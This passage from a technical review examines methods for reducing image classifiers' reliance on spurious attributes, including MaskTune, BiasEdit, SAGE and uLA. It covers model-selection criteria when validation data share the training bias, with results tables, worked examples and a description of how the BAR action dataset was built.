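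These averages use the best model on each test set, which a developer can't identify from biased data alone. Choosing a model takes extra information, but Teney and colleagues see an advantage in needing it only at this last step. The developer could use a small out-of-distribution validation set, or an expert could look at the input gradients and reject models that use the wrong part of the image.

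Picking the best of many models by test accuracy can also select one that did well by chance. To check for this, Teney and colleagues trained models on cartoons, photographs and sketches, chose the one that did best on paintings, and tested it on recognising horses and people in a separate collection of photographs. Its area under the curve, a ranking measure with a maximum of 100, was 79.7, compared with 74.6 for the best of 64 models trained without the penalty. The selected model had therefore learned something useful beyond the images used to select it.

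A developer can avoid choosing among the models by adding up their scores. This improved accuracy on BAR, but Teney and colleagues stress that the benefit depends on the more complex solutions being better for the task.

### Masking what the network looks at

MaskTune, a method from 2022, changes the images instead of the training loss. It trains a network normally, masks the regions of each training image that matter most to the network's prediction, and continues training on the masked images. If the network had classified waterbirds by the water, it would have to use the bird instead. MaskTune needs neither bias-conflicting examples nor a validation set for choosing the model.

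The method works only if the true and spurious features are in different parts of the image. If the network already uses the bird, masking may remove the bird and leave the background. If the two features share pixels, as shape and colour do in a coloured digit, masking removes both.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, trained MaskTune on red and green digits sorted into two classes. Its worst-group accuracy was 2.2% and its average accuracy was 52.5%. In another of their experiments on this dataset, a classifier with 0% worst-group accuracy averaged 99.1%. MaskTune's low average therefore suggests that masking damaged the classifier more generally, beyond leaving it dependent on colour.

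### Editing images to create the missing groups

*BiasEdit* (Seo, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses pretrained models to create the missing examples. A vision-language model, which describes images in text, first lists keywords for each training image, such as "male", "tie" and "glasses". A statistical rule then selects one keyword per class as the spurious attribute.

For a class c and a keyword a, let Z_c be 1 if an image belongs to the class and W_a be 1 if the keyword appears in its list. The keyword has to make the class more likely:

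$$P(Z_c = 1 \mid W_a = 1) > P(Z_c = 1)$$

Among the keywords that meet this condition, the rule picks the one with the highest mutual information with the class, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the class from knowing whether the keyword is present:

$$\text{MI}(Z_c; W_a) = H(Z_c) - H(Z_c \mid W_a)$$

Suppose a dataset has 500 young and 500 old faces, and the keyword "woman" appears for 480 of the young and 20 of the old. Then 96% of the images with this keyword are young, and the mutual information between the keyword and age is 0.76 bits out of a possible 1. If "snow" appears for only one face, which is young, 100% of the images with "snow" are young, but the mutual information is only about 0.001 bits. "Man", which appears for the other 500 faces, has the same mutual information as "woman" but makes "young" less likely, so the first condition excludes it.

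Both parts of the rule mattered on BFFHQ. The first condition alone gave the keywords "snacks" for young people and "brazil" for old people, while mutual information alone gave "man" for both. Together they gave "woman" for young people and "man" for old people. The results were the same with 0%, 1% and 5% bias-conflicting examples. A competing method, B2T, looks for keywords among the images a classifier gets wrong. With 5% bias-conflicting examples, its top keywords for the two classes were "man" and "woman", but with none they were "glasses" and "jugglings".

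A pretrained image editor then follows written instructions to make two new versions of each training image. One edit changes only the attribute, for example by turning a young woman into a young man. The other changes only the class, for example by turning a young woman into an old woman. Seo and colleagues add both versions to the original data and train an ordinary ERM classifier on the result. With two classes and no failed edits, two thirds of the new training set is bias-conflicting.

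#### Results on fully biased data

Seo and colleagues tested BiasEdit on four datasets after removing all bias-conflicting training examples. In one of them, Dogs & Cats, the class is species and the spurious attribute is fur brightness. They used a random 20% of the training set for validation and picked the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. The table gives the unweighted mean of the accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting test images, with the bias-conflicting accuracy in brackets. For datasets with more than two classes, such as Colored MNIST, this mean gives the aligned images more weight than group-balanced accuracy does.

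| Method | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 50.3% (0.6%) | 68.6% (38.0%) | 58.7% (20.0%) | 58.4% (21.7%) |
| Learning from Failure | 50.6% (1.1%) | 68.7% (39.5%) | 56.9% (30.4%) | 61.7% (39.9%) |
| Best of seven earlier methods | 51.4% (2.9%) | 74.1% (49.1%) | 60.7% (23.6%) | 69.4% (54.7%) |
| BiasEdit | 94.0% (91.3%) | 80.7% (62.5%) | 78.0% (59.0%) | 74.9% (58.3%) |

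Most of the seven earlier methods scored within a few points of ERM. The main exceptions were DeNetDM, which varies the depth of the network, on BFFHQ, and SelecMix, which blends pairs of training images, on Waterbirds. An improved version of Learning from Failure beat BiasEdit on the bias-conflicting Waterbirds images, with 63.1% accuracy, but its accuracy on the bias-aligned images fell to 48.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

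On BFFHQ, BiasEdit classified 98.9% of the bias-aligned images correctly but only 62.5% of the bias-conflicting ones, even though most of its training images should have been bias-conflicting. This may be because edited images look different from real ones, so the network can learn to ignore gender in edited images while still using it in real ones. Choosing the checkpoint on biased data may also favour networks that use gender.

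The gain was smaller on messier data, a set of web images of doctors and nurses for which the rule identified gender as the spurious attribute. Mean accuracy rose from 68.2% with ERM to 70.7%. Accuracy improved by 9 points on bias-conflicting images but fell by 4 on bias-aligned ones.

#### Which part of the method helps?

BiasEdit triples the size of the training set, so Seo and colleagues checked whether the extra data explained the gain. They also tested each kind of edit alone and tried generating new images from edited captions instead of editing the original images. The table uses the same mean accuracy measure as before, again on fully biased data.

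| Training data | Colored MNIST | BFFHQ | Dogs & Cats | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images only | 50.3% | 68.6% | 58.7% | 58.4% |
| Original and attribute edits | 94.4% | 78.9% | 73.4% | 66.9% |
| Original and class edits | 63.1% | 75.5% | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| Original and both edits | 94.0% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 74.9% |
| The same mixture, cut to the original size | 92.7% | 80.3% | 73.1% | 74.1% |
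| Original and images generated from captions | 69.1% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |

Dataset size made a difference of about 5 points on Dogs & Cats and little elsewhere. Generating images from captions worked much less well than editing the originals, and on BFFHQ it did worse than ERM. Seo and colleagues explain that a caption leaves out details such as pose and camera angle, so the generated images differ from the originals in many ways besides the intended one. An edited image keeps most of these details.

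#### Does "no annotation" still describe it?

BiasEdit needs no labels for the spurious attribute, but it relies heavily on knowledge from outside the dataset. The vision-language model provides a vocabulary in which "woman" and "young" are separate properties. A fully biased version of BFFHQ contains no young men, but the editor can produce a convincing one because it has learned from other images what young men look like. Seo and colleagues found that stronger pretrained models gave better results on BFFHQ.

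The results table therefore compares methods with unequal information. For the three photographic datasets, all the classifiers started from random weights, and none of the baselines used a captioning or editing model. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of BiasEdit's procedure from the benefit of access to such models.

The outside knowledge doesn't fully determine which feature is spurious either. The rule discards the class name and assumes that the most informative remaining keyword is spurious. If the vision-language model had listed "wrinkles" for most of the old faces, the rule could have picked that keyword, although wrinkles are part of what makes a face look old. Removing them would produce young-looking faces labelled "old". The method also can't detect attributes that the model has no word for or doesn't mention. It needs no annotation of the training set, but saying that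 it uses no supervision about the bias would be too strong.

### Generating more images from rare clusters

Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, generate whole new images but don't need to name the spurious attribute. Their method works as follows:

1. Compute features for the training images with CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, and cluster the images of each class by these features.
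2. Create a new "word" for each cluster and finetune Stable Diffusion, a pretrained image generator, on prompts that combine the class name with this word.
3. Merge clusters with very similar words, then generate as many new images as the training set contains, drawing small clusters more often than large ones.
4. Train an ERM network on the original and generated images.
5. Generate a small set with equal numbers from every merged cluster and use it to refit the last layer, as DFR does with real group-balanced data.

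SAGE clusters images within each class, which limits what it can do on fully biased data. On Waterbirds, it found two clusters of 25 training images each in which the bird and background didn't match, and it could generate more images like these. Without any such images, SAGE would have no cluster of waterbirds on land to draw from. Its worst-group accuracy was 89.5% on Waterbirds and 85.7% on CelebA, but both training sets contain bias-conflicting examples.

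The more relevant test is MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs. All the training cats are on sofas or beds and all the training dogs are with benches or bikes, while every test image shows a cat or dog on a shelf. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes rose from 64.2% with ERM to 79.1%. This test is easier than one that reverses the correlation, because shelves aren't associated with either class. The test set is also small, with 201 cats and 259 dogs.

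Without the refitting step, Luo and colleagues' targeted generation raised MetaShift accuracy to 70.3%. Adding the same number of images generated from the class name alone gave 65.6%, so most of the gain came from generating images of the rarer clusters. The refitting step was sensitive to the number of generated images it used. Without the generated training images, refitting with two images per cluster gave 62.6%, below ERM, while six per cluster gave 73.4%. A developer with no data from the new background would find it hard to choose between two and six.

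Like BiasEdit, SAGE depends on outside knowledge. CLIP determines which images count as similar, and Stable Diffusion fills in details that the training images lack. Luo and colleagues' description of SAGE as independent of external models is true only in that SAGE uses no separate tool to name or locate the spurious attribute.

### Unseen combinations of shape and colour

In some datasets, only some of the possible groups are missing. To test this case, Tsirigotis and colleagues built sMPI3D from photographs of a robotic arm holding a coloured object. The class is the object's shape and the spurious attribute is its colour. Each shape appears in only some of the six colours in training, but in all six in the test set. For example, the training set may contain red cubes and blue spheres but no blue cubes.

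The validation set is missing the same combinations as the training set, so group labels do not help in choosing a model. The table gives group-balanced accuracy.

| Colours per shape in training | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of combinations seen in training | 33.3% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| ERM | 31.9% | 47.7% | 71.9% | 83.1% |
| Group DRO (with group labels) | 31.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 82.2% |
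| *Just Train Twice* | 31.9% | 48.9% | 67.8% | 83.3% |
| uLA | 59.6% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 98.1% |

ERM's accuracy is always close to the share of combinations seen in training, as expected if it gets nearly all the familiar combinations right and nearly all the new ones wrong. Group DRO does no better, even with a group label for every training image, because it can't raise the weight of a group that has no images. With three colours per shape, half the combinations are familiar, so even perfect accuracy on them would contribute only 50 points to uLA's overall accuracy. uLA must therefore get at least 61% of the new combinations right.

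Logit adjustment can work here, unlike on fully biased data, because each colour still appears with several shapes. If the training set has no blue cubes, the adjustment effectively removes "cube" from the possible answers for blue objects during training. The network still has to distinguish the other shapes, but it no longer learns that a blue object can't be a cube.

But this doesn't seem to be the main reason for uLA's gain. On sMPI3D, uLA did much worse with its proxy than with the true attribute. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute its improvement over the other methods to self-supervised pretraining.

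That pretraining used only the training images, without labels, so uLA needed no outside data here, but it may still have drawn on outside knowledge. MoCoV2+ trains a network to match altered versions of the same image, which usually differ in colour, among other things. The network therefore becomes less sensitive to colour, which happens to be the spurious attribute in sMPI3D. The same pretraining might help less if the task were to recognise colour and the spurious attribute were shape.

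## How is a model chosen when the validation data share the bias?

Nearly every method described so far has settings that the developer must choose, such as the upweighting factor in *Just Train Twice* or the strength of the forgetting loss in SIFER. Developers usually train one model for each combination of settings and keep the one with the highest validation accuracy. If the validation set has the same bias as the training set, this procedure favours models that rely on the spurious attribute.

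Suppose a developer has 1,000 validation images with roughly the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the Waterbirds training set, and must choose between two models. Model A relies heavily on the background, and model B relies on it much less.

| Group | Images | Correct, model A | Correct, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 726 | 701 |
| Landbird on water | 38 | 24 | 34 |
| Waterbird on land | 12 | 5 | 10 |
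| Waterbird on water | 220 | 213 | 205 |
| All | 1,000 | 968 | 950 |

Model A is chosen because its validation accuracy is 96.8% and model B's is 95.0%, although its worst-group accuracy is 42% and model B's is 83%. Model B gets 15 more bias-conflicting images right than model A, but it gets 33 more bias-aligned images wrong.

More generally, suppose a less biased model gains Δ_c points on bias-conflicting examples and loses Δ_a points on bias-aligned ones. With a bias-aligned share of ρ, it has the higher average validation accuracy only if

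$$\Delta_a < \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\,\Delta_c$$

Suppose a debiased model gains 40 points on bias-conflicting examples. If ρ, the share of bias-aligned examples in the validation data, is 0.95, a loss of more than 2.1 points on those examples lowers overall validation accuracy. At a ρ of 0.995, the limit is only 0.2 points. On fully biased data any such loss lowers validation accuracy, and debiased models usually lose some accuracy on bias-aligned examples.

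With group labels, the developer would choose model B, but the choice would still be noisy. There are only 12 waterbirds on land, so a single image changes the accuracy on that group by 8 points.

### Does including standard training in the search help?

The argument by Tiwari and Shenoy that tuning makes SIFER at least as good as ERM rests on a simple inequality. Write λ for the settings, 0 for no forgetting, and λ̂ for the settings that win the search. Then

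$$\text{Acc}_{\text{val}}(\hat\lambda) \geq \text{Acc}_{\text{val}}(0)$$

This is always true of the validation images. It extends to other data only if they resemble the validation data and the validation set is large enough that λ̂ wasn't chosen by luck.

If model A is the ERM network and model B comes from SIFER, the search selects model A, and the developer gains nothing from SIFER. The search can also select a model that does worse than ERM on the shifted data, even when ERM is one of the candidates. Suppose another setting gives a model C that gets 729, 22, 3 and 218 images right in the four groups. Model C has the highest overall accuracy, 97.2%, so the search selects it, but its worst-group accuracy is 25%, compared with 42% for ERM.

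The same limit applies to other methods that contain standard training as a special case. GERNE with β = −1 is ERM with balanced classes, and uLA with η = 0 applies no logit adjustment. Including these settings in the search guards against choosing a model worse than standard training only if the selection criterion ranks models in the same order as their performance on the shifted test data.

### Worst-class accuracy

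The simplest substitute is to select the model whose lowest class accuracy is highest. This needs only class labels, and Asaad and colleagues use it when they have no group labels. It rules out models that perform poorly on a small class, but it doesn't separate the groups within a class. In the example, it still selects model A, whose lowest class accuracy is 94.0%, compared with 92.7% for the other model.

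How well the rule works depends on how large the worst group is within its class. On CelebA, blond men make up 5.7% of the blond people in the training set. If the validation set has the same proportions, then

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{blond}} = 0.943\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blond women}} + 0.057\,\text{Acc}_{\text{blond men}}$$

A model that is 40 points worse on blond men scores only 2.3 points lower on this criterion. On the standard Waterbirds validation set, where half of the waterbirds are on land, a 40-point drop on that half lowers the score by 20 points.

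The results that Asaad and colleagues list for several methods show this difference. Some of these results come from an earlier benchmark study with the same settings. None of the methods below uses group labels on the training set. Each cell gives worst-group test accuracy, first with group-labelled validation data and then with validation data that has only class labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
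|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% → 69.1% | 57.6% → 57.6% | 63.2% → 63.2% |
| Resampling | 70.0% → 70.0% | 82.2% → 74.1% | 68.2% → 61.0% |
| DFR | 89.0% → 89.0% | 86.3% → 73.7% | 63.9% → 64.4% |
| GERNE | 90.2% → 89.9% | 86.3% → 74.2% | 71.0% → 63.1% |

Like GERNE, resampling and DFR show a large drop on CelebA and none on Waterbirds. Without validation group labels, GERNE's advantage over ERM shrinks from 29 to 17 points on CelebA and disappears on CivilComments. The standard deviation of GERNE's CelebA results over three runs also rises from 0.1 to 2.5 points. DFR's drop on CelebA probably has a second cause, because DFR normally uses the validation group labels to balance the data for refitting the last layer.

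### Balancing over a biased model's predictions

Tsirigotis and colleagues replace the missing group labels in the validation set with predictions of the biased probe that uLA already uses for training. They sort the validation images into cells S according to the true class y and the probe's prediction ŷ_bias. With K classes there are K² cells, and a candidate model f gets the score

$$\widehat{\text{BalAcc}}(f) = \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,\,\hat y_{\text{bias}}} \text{Acc}\big(f;\, S_{y,\hat y_{\text{bias}}}\big)$$

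If the probe classifies birds by the background alone, the four cells are exactly the four groups, and the score is the group-balanced accuracy. The table gives the scores of models A and B with three probes. The second probe predicts the class that doesn't match the background in a random 10% of the images.

| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 94.0% | 92.7% |
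| Balanced over cells, probe follows the background exactly | 75.3% | 90.5% |
| Balanced over cells, probe follows it in 90% of images | 90.6% | 93.2% |
| Balanced over cells, probe predicts every class correctly | 95.8% | 94.2% |

With the second probe, most images in the two cells meant for bias-conflicting images are actually bias-aligned. The criterion still selects model B, but by a margin of less than 3 points instead of 15. With the third probe, these two cells are empty, so the criterion averages only the other two and again selects model A.

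Tsirigotis and colleagues used Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% bias-conflicting examples to test the effect of the probe. They ran two searches over the same range of settings, one with a linear probe on self-supervised features and one with a biased network trained entirely on class labels. The correlation between the criterion and group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with self-supervised features (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89) and 0.69 without them (0.59 to 0.77). The intervals overlap slightly.

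They attribute the difference to overfitting. A network trained on class labels can fit the whole training set, and the criterion then reduces to ordinary in-distribution accuracy. A linear probe can't easily do this, so its criterion remained informative even among the highest-scoring models, from which the developer has to choose.

For Waterbirds and CelebA, they use the lowest cell accuracy instead of the mean because they found it more suitable for tasks with few classes. A likely reason is that having more classes leaves fewer images per cell. With ten classes and a perfect probe, 90 of the 100 cells contain only bias-conflicting images. If 1% of 5,000 validation images are bias-conflicting, there are only 50 images for those 90 cells, and the lowest accuracy would usually come from a cell with a single image.

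If the same probe is used for training and selection and it misses the spurious attribute, training doesn't correct for the attribute and the selection criterion doesn't detect the failure. The search also covers the probe's own settings, such as its training length. If each trial is scored with its own probe, the scores aren't fully comparable, because a less biased probe can give the same model a higher score. For example, Model B scores 90.5% with the first probe in the table and 93.2% with the second.

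### Estimated groups from early-stopped models

A related procedure takes the groups from the errors of early-stopped models. As Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang describe it in *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, it works as follows:

1. Train a first model for only one pass through the data, and choose its other settings by average validation accuracy.
2. Use M such biased models to label the validation set M times. Each time, the images that the model misclassifies form the estimated minority.
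3. Train candidates for the second model with importance weighting or group DRO, using a first model's errors on the training set as the minority.
4. Keep the candidate f with the highest value of

$$C(f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \text{WGA}\big(f;\, \hat V_i\big)$$

Here V̂_i is the validation set with the groups estimated by biased model i, and WGA is worst-group accuracy. Average validation accuracy favours biased models, which is normally a weakness but is useful in step 1, where the first model should be biased.

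Averaging over several biased models reduces the effect of chance errors, because an image that only one of the M models misclassifies affects just one term of the average, while an image that all of them misclassify belongs to every estimated minority. Bardenhagen and colleagues found that averaging made the choice of when to stop training the second model more reliable. They also report that the criterion correlates well with true worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Colored MNIST.

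Fixing the first stage at one pass leaves one less setting to tune, but the length of a pass depends on the dataset. One pass through CelebA covers 162,770 images, 34 times as many as one through Waterbirds. *Just Train Twice* worked best on Waterbirds with 40 to 60 passes, although it may have used a different learning rate.

In *Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations* (2021), Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang report that the procedure recovers the worst-group performance of methods that use true group labels. The figures listed by Tsirigotis and colleagues only partly support this claim. These figures come from several papers, so small differences between them mean little.

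| Method | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| ERM | yes | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| *Just Train Twice* | yes | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues | no | 78.5% | 78.9% |
| MaskTune | no | 86.4% | 78.0% |
| uLA | no | 86.1% | 86.5% |

The procedure comes within about 2 points of *Just Train Twice* on CelebA but falls 7.5 points short on Waterbirds. Perhaps most surprisingly, using group labels to choose an ordinary ERM network (second row) raises worst-group accuracy by 14 points on Waterbirds and 31 on CelebA, without any debiasing method. In Asaad and colleagues' results, by contrast, group labels made no difference to ERM. The discrepancy may arise because the two searches covered different settings and stopping times. Labels can help only if the candidates include a less biased network.

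### Inferred environments

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2025) combine label-free selection with last-layer retraining in *Exploiting What Trained Models Learn for Making Them Robust to Spurious Correlations*. Their method, EVaLS (environment-based validation and loss-based sampling), keeps the features of a trained ERM network fixed. An earlier version, *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, describes the steps in detail.

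The method randomly splits the validation set into two parts. In the first part, it ranks the examples of each class by the ERM network's loss and selects the k highest and k lowest. It then refits the last layer on these 2k examples per class. The high-loss examples should mostly be bias-conflicting and the low-loss ones mostly bias-aligned, so the selected set should be nearly balanced.

The choice of k strongly affects both the size and the balance of the sample. Suppose the first part contains 116 waterbirds, 6 of them on land. If those 6 have the highest losses, k = 6 gives a balanced set, but with only 12 waterbirds. With k = 30 there are 60 waterbirds, and at most 10% of them are on land. The theoretical analysis of when such a sample can balance the groups assumes that, within each class, the network's outputs for the majority and the minority follow two normal distributions.

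EVaLS uses the second part of the validation set to choose k and the other settings. EIIL, described earlier, splits this part into two environments, and EVaLS divides each by class, which gives four environments when there are two classes. EVaLS then selects the model with the highest accuracy in its worst environment.

This works to the extent that the environments differ in their share of bias-conflicting examples. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* measures this as the "group shift", the difference in the minority's share between the two environments of a class. This shift averages 28.7 points across the datasets with spurious correlations.

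A CelebA-like example shows how much this could help. Suppose the blond people are split into two environments, and men make up 2.8% of the large one and 31.5% of the small one, which contains a tenth of the blond people. A model that is 40 points less accurate on blond men than on blond women then loses 12.6 points of accuracy in the small environment, compared with 2.3 points of worst-class accuracy. Accuracy in the small environment still understates the model's weakness on blond men, because most people there are women.

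A cruder split also worked to some extent in several cases. It passes the ERM network's features through a random linear layer and separates the examples that this layer classifies correctly from those it misclassifies. This result suggests that the features of a biased network contain a lot of information about the groups.

Label-free selection seems less suited to other kinds of imbalance. The earlier version of the work highlights EVaLS-GL, a variant that uses group labels to choose its settings, for MultiNLI and CivilComments.

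Group labels can also mislead if they cover only one of several spurious attributes. The same work tests this using images with a CIFAR-10 photograph on top and a red or green digit or piece of clothing below. The photograph determines the class. The kind of object below and its colour are both spurious, but the group labels record only the kind. Methods that used fewer group labels were better at reducing reliance on the two attributes together. A developer who selects by worst-group accuracy on the labelled attribute has no reason to reject a model that relies on colour.

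### Pseudo worst-group accuracy

The branching network of Garg and colleagues supplies its own pseudo-groups for validation. Each of its easy and hard branches forms one pseudo-group, and pseudo worst-group accuracy is the lowest validation accuracy in any of them. Garg and colleagues use it to tune the settings, to decide when to stop training, and to choose the number of rounds of splitting. They accept another round unless the score falls below the best earlier one by more than

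$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

where p* is the best earlier score and n_worst the number of images in the worst branch. With p* = 0.82 and 100 images, the tolerance is 7.5 points.

The score differs from worst-group accuracy because each branch belongs to a class, so an image's branch also determines its predicted class. The accuracy in the hard waterbird branch is therefore the share of its images that show waterbirds, not the share of waterbirds on land that the network classifies correctly.

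Suppose this branch receives 10 of the 12 waterbirds on land in the validation set of 1,000 images. If 1% of the 730 landbirds on land also end up there, accuracy in the branch is about 59%. If 3% do, it falls to 31%, although the network recognises waterbirds on land just as well. Garg and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that, under severe class imbalance, a few wrongly routed examples from a large class can outnumber the true minority in a hard branch.

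Across the checkpoints of a training run, the rank correlation between the score and true worst-group accuracy was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on a five-class version of Colored MNIST, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on ISIC, a dataset of skin lesions. The CelebA result is the most relevant here, since the Waterbirds validation set is balanced across groups and the Colored MNIST one has no correlation between colour and class. These correlations only cover checkpoints within a run, so they don't directly show how well the score ranks different settings.

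The correlation was only 0.43 on UMNIST. The task there is to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9, and the digit 8 is rare in training. Garg and colleagues attribute the low correlation to weak simplicity bias, because the first network classifies many 8s correctly and sends them to the easy branch. They consider the method robust to this problem, since its worst-group accuracy was still 93.7%. But ERM reached 93.9%, and always stopping after the first split would have given 94.4%.

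GEORGE uses a similar rule with clusters instead of branches. It keeps the model with the highest validation accuracy on its worst cluster. The validation examples that XRM flags can also help choose a model this way.

### Can a developer avoid the choice?

A method with nothing to tune doesn't need a selection criterion, and MaskTune has almost nothing to tune. In figures from Tsirigotis and colleagues, it beats ERM chosen without group labels by 31 points on CelebA and 14 on Waterbirds. But a developer can't adapt its fixed procedure to a dataset where it works badly, such as the red and green digits. Fixed settings may also rely on group labels, if researchers chose them by checking worst-group accuracy on the usual benchmarks.

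A developer could also make a less biased validation set. Seo and colleagues point out that BiasEdit could edit validation images as it does training images. The developer could then measure accuracy on old women and young men even if the original data contained neither. Seo and colleagues did not use such a set for their main results, and any errors BiasEdit makes in identifying the spurious attribute would also affect the set. A classifier that relied on traces left by the editor might also score well on it.

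### Checkpoints chosen on biased data and on test data

To measure the effect of the selection rule, Seo and colleagues trained earlier methods under identical conditions. From each run, they evaluated the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the in-distribution validation set and the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on the bias-conflicting test images. Several earlier papers had chosen their final models by accuracy on those test images.

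The table gives accuracy on bias-conflicting test images, first for the checkpoint chosen on in-distribution data and then for the one chosen on the test set. The header percentages show how much of the training data is bias-conflicting. LfF is Learning from Failure, and BE is an extension that amplifies the first model's bias. SoftCon uses contrastive learning, DFA swaps features between images, and BiasAdv trains on adversarial examples.

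| Method | BFFHQ, 1% | BFFHQ, 5% | Dogs & Cats, 1% | Dogs & Cats, 5% | Waterbirds, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.5 → 58.8 | 76.9 → 80.8 | 27.3 → 37.9 | 56.6 → 59.9 | 46.0 → 60.2 |
| LfF | 54.6 → 65.7 | 72.6 → 79.0 | 46.1 → 70.8 | 48.3 → 82.1 | 70.6 → 77.4 |
| LfF + BE | 55.6 → 73.5 | 68.1 → 84.9 | 58.0 → 83.3 | 75.5 → 88.2 | 81.2 → 86.2 |
| SoftCon | 59.4 → 62.1 | 78.8 → 83.8 | 32.0 → 41.6 | 69.5 → 73.8 | 48.9 → 57.9 |
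| DFA | 51.5 → 63.5 | 73.4 → 78.6 | 33.7 → 65.9 | 47.8 → 80.9 | 58.2 → 77.9 |
| SelecMix | 62.8 → 73.6 | 76.3 → 82.9 | 41.1 → 88.2 | 40.4 → 89.4 | 52.7 → 87.1 |
| BiasAdv | 53.1 → 57.3 | 68.1 → 73.6 | 21.1 → 35.5 | 40.1 → 51.3 | 40.4 → 54.8 |
| DeNetDM | 59.5 → 64.1 | 70.8 → 75.0 | 17.7 → 29.1 | 38.3 → 49.9 | 41.5 → 56.3 |

The rule for selecting checkpoints can change which method looks better. On Dogs & Cats with 5% bias-conflicting examples, SelecMix is 16 points below ERM with checkpoints selected on in-distribution data and 30 points above it with checkpoints selected on test data. Learning from Failure and DFA also go from below ERM to well above it. ERM gains from test-based selection too, by 14 points on Waterbirds, so a fair comparison has to use the same rule for the baseline.

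Much of the apparent gain from test-based selection comes from sacrificing accuracy on the bias-aligned images. The SelecMix checkpoint that classifies 89.4% of the bias-conflicting dogs and cats correctly gets only 21.5% of the bias-aligned ones right. It seems to have learned something close to the opposite bias, since a network that used only fur brightness, but in reverse, would score 100% on the bias-conflicting images and 0% on the bias-aligned ones. The mean of the checkpoint's two accuracies is 55.5%, compared with 77.7% for ERM under the same selection rule.

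A model selected on in-distribution data can still be much less accurate on bias-aligned images than on bias-conflicting ones. On Waterbirds with 5% bias-conflicting examples, the LfF + BE checkpoint chosen this way scores 81.2% on bias-conflicting images but 34.7% on bias-aligned ones. If a method produces only checkpoints with such an imbalance, no selection rule can fix it.

BiasEdit depends less on the selection rule. Changing the rule raises its accuracy on bias-conflicting images by 6.0 and 2.9 points on BFFHQ and by 8.8 and 5.3 points on Dogs & Cats, for shares of 1% and 5% respectively. With in-distribution selection, it also has the highest mean accuracy of all the methods in these four cases.

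### Hidden supervision in published results

The table lists the main ways researchers use information about the bias to choose a model, even when they train it without group labels.

| Information used for selection | Example | Why it goes beyond in-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | Earlier papers, according to Seo and colleagues; Park and colleagues | The test set lacks the training bias |
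| Group-balanced accuracy on the validation set | SIFER on CelebA | Computing it requires the gender of each person |
| Validation images from new contexts | NICO, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings | A model that relies on familiar surroundings scores badly |
| A validation set with balanced groups | Waterbirds; Colored MNIST in the experiments of Garg and colleagues | Class labels are enough to reveal reliance on the attribute |

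Selecting models on test data also affects the scores of the group-supervised methods used for comparison. Asaad and colleagues state that, for methods with group labels in both training and validation, they select by worst-group accuracy on the test set. ERM doesn't use group labels in training, so differences in its score between categories reflect how the model was selected. On CelebA, ERM scores 62.6% when selected on the test set and 57.6% in the two categories that select on validation data. On Waterbirds, it scores 69.1% in all three categories.

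Tiwari and Shenoy tuned SIFER on CelebA using unbiased accuracy, which has the same effect as providing group labels for validation. Tuning this way reveals how much forgetting suits the task, which a developer with only biased data doesn't know. NICO's validation set helps in a less obvious way. Its images don't need context labels, but the set contains contexts that are absent from training, so ordinary accuracy measures how well a model copes with a change of context.

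A balanced validation set helps a method in a way that is easy to overlook, because the set comes with the dataset. A strict test on Waterbirds would require taking the validation images from the training set instead. A random fifth of the training set would contain only about 11 of its 56 images of waterbirds on land, which is very few for comparing models, and would leave about 45 for training.

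## How large are the gains on the BAR action dataset?

Reported gains over ERM on BAR range from less than one point to about 30, and some methods do worse than ERM. Much of this spread comes from differences in the ERM baseline, which scores from 35% to 63% on the original version of the dataset. The debiasing methods in the results table below score between 63% and 72% on that version.

### The construction of BAR

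BAR (biased action recognition) consists of 2,595 photographs of six actions. Nam and colleagues created it as a realistic test in which the spurious attribute has no labels. They searched imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with actions and places, for actions that usually happen in one kind of place. The six places also had to differ enough for a classifier to recognise each action from its place alone.

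| Action | Typical place | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing | rock wall | 326 | 105 |
| Diving | underwater | 520 | 159 |
| Fishing | water surface | 163 | 42 |
| Racing | paved track | 336 | 132 |
| Throwing | playing field | 317 | 85 |
| Vaulting | sky | 279 | 131 |
| Total | | 1,941 | 654 |

The photographs come from two action datasets, including imSitu, and from Google Image Search. Nam and colleagues merged some similar actions, so "throwing" includes hurling, pitching and flinging. They removed illustrations and photographs with plain backgrounds or the wrong gesture.

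They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to sort the remaining photographs. The workers answered yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph clearly showed the action and whether it showed the typical place, and they drew a box around that place. For fishing and vaulting, they were told to count the water or sky only if it filled more than 90% of the background. Photographs with the typical place went into the training set and those without it into the test set. Nam and colleagues left out photographs that were invalid according to the workers' answers.

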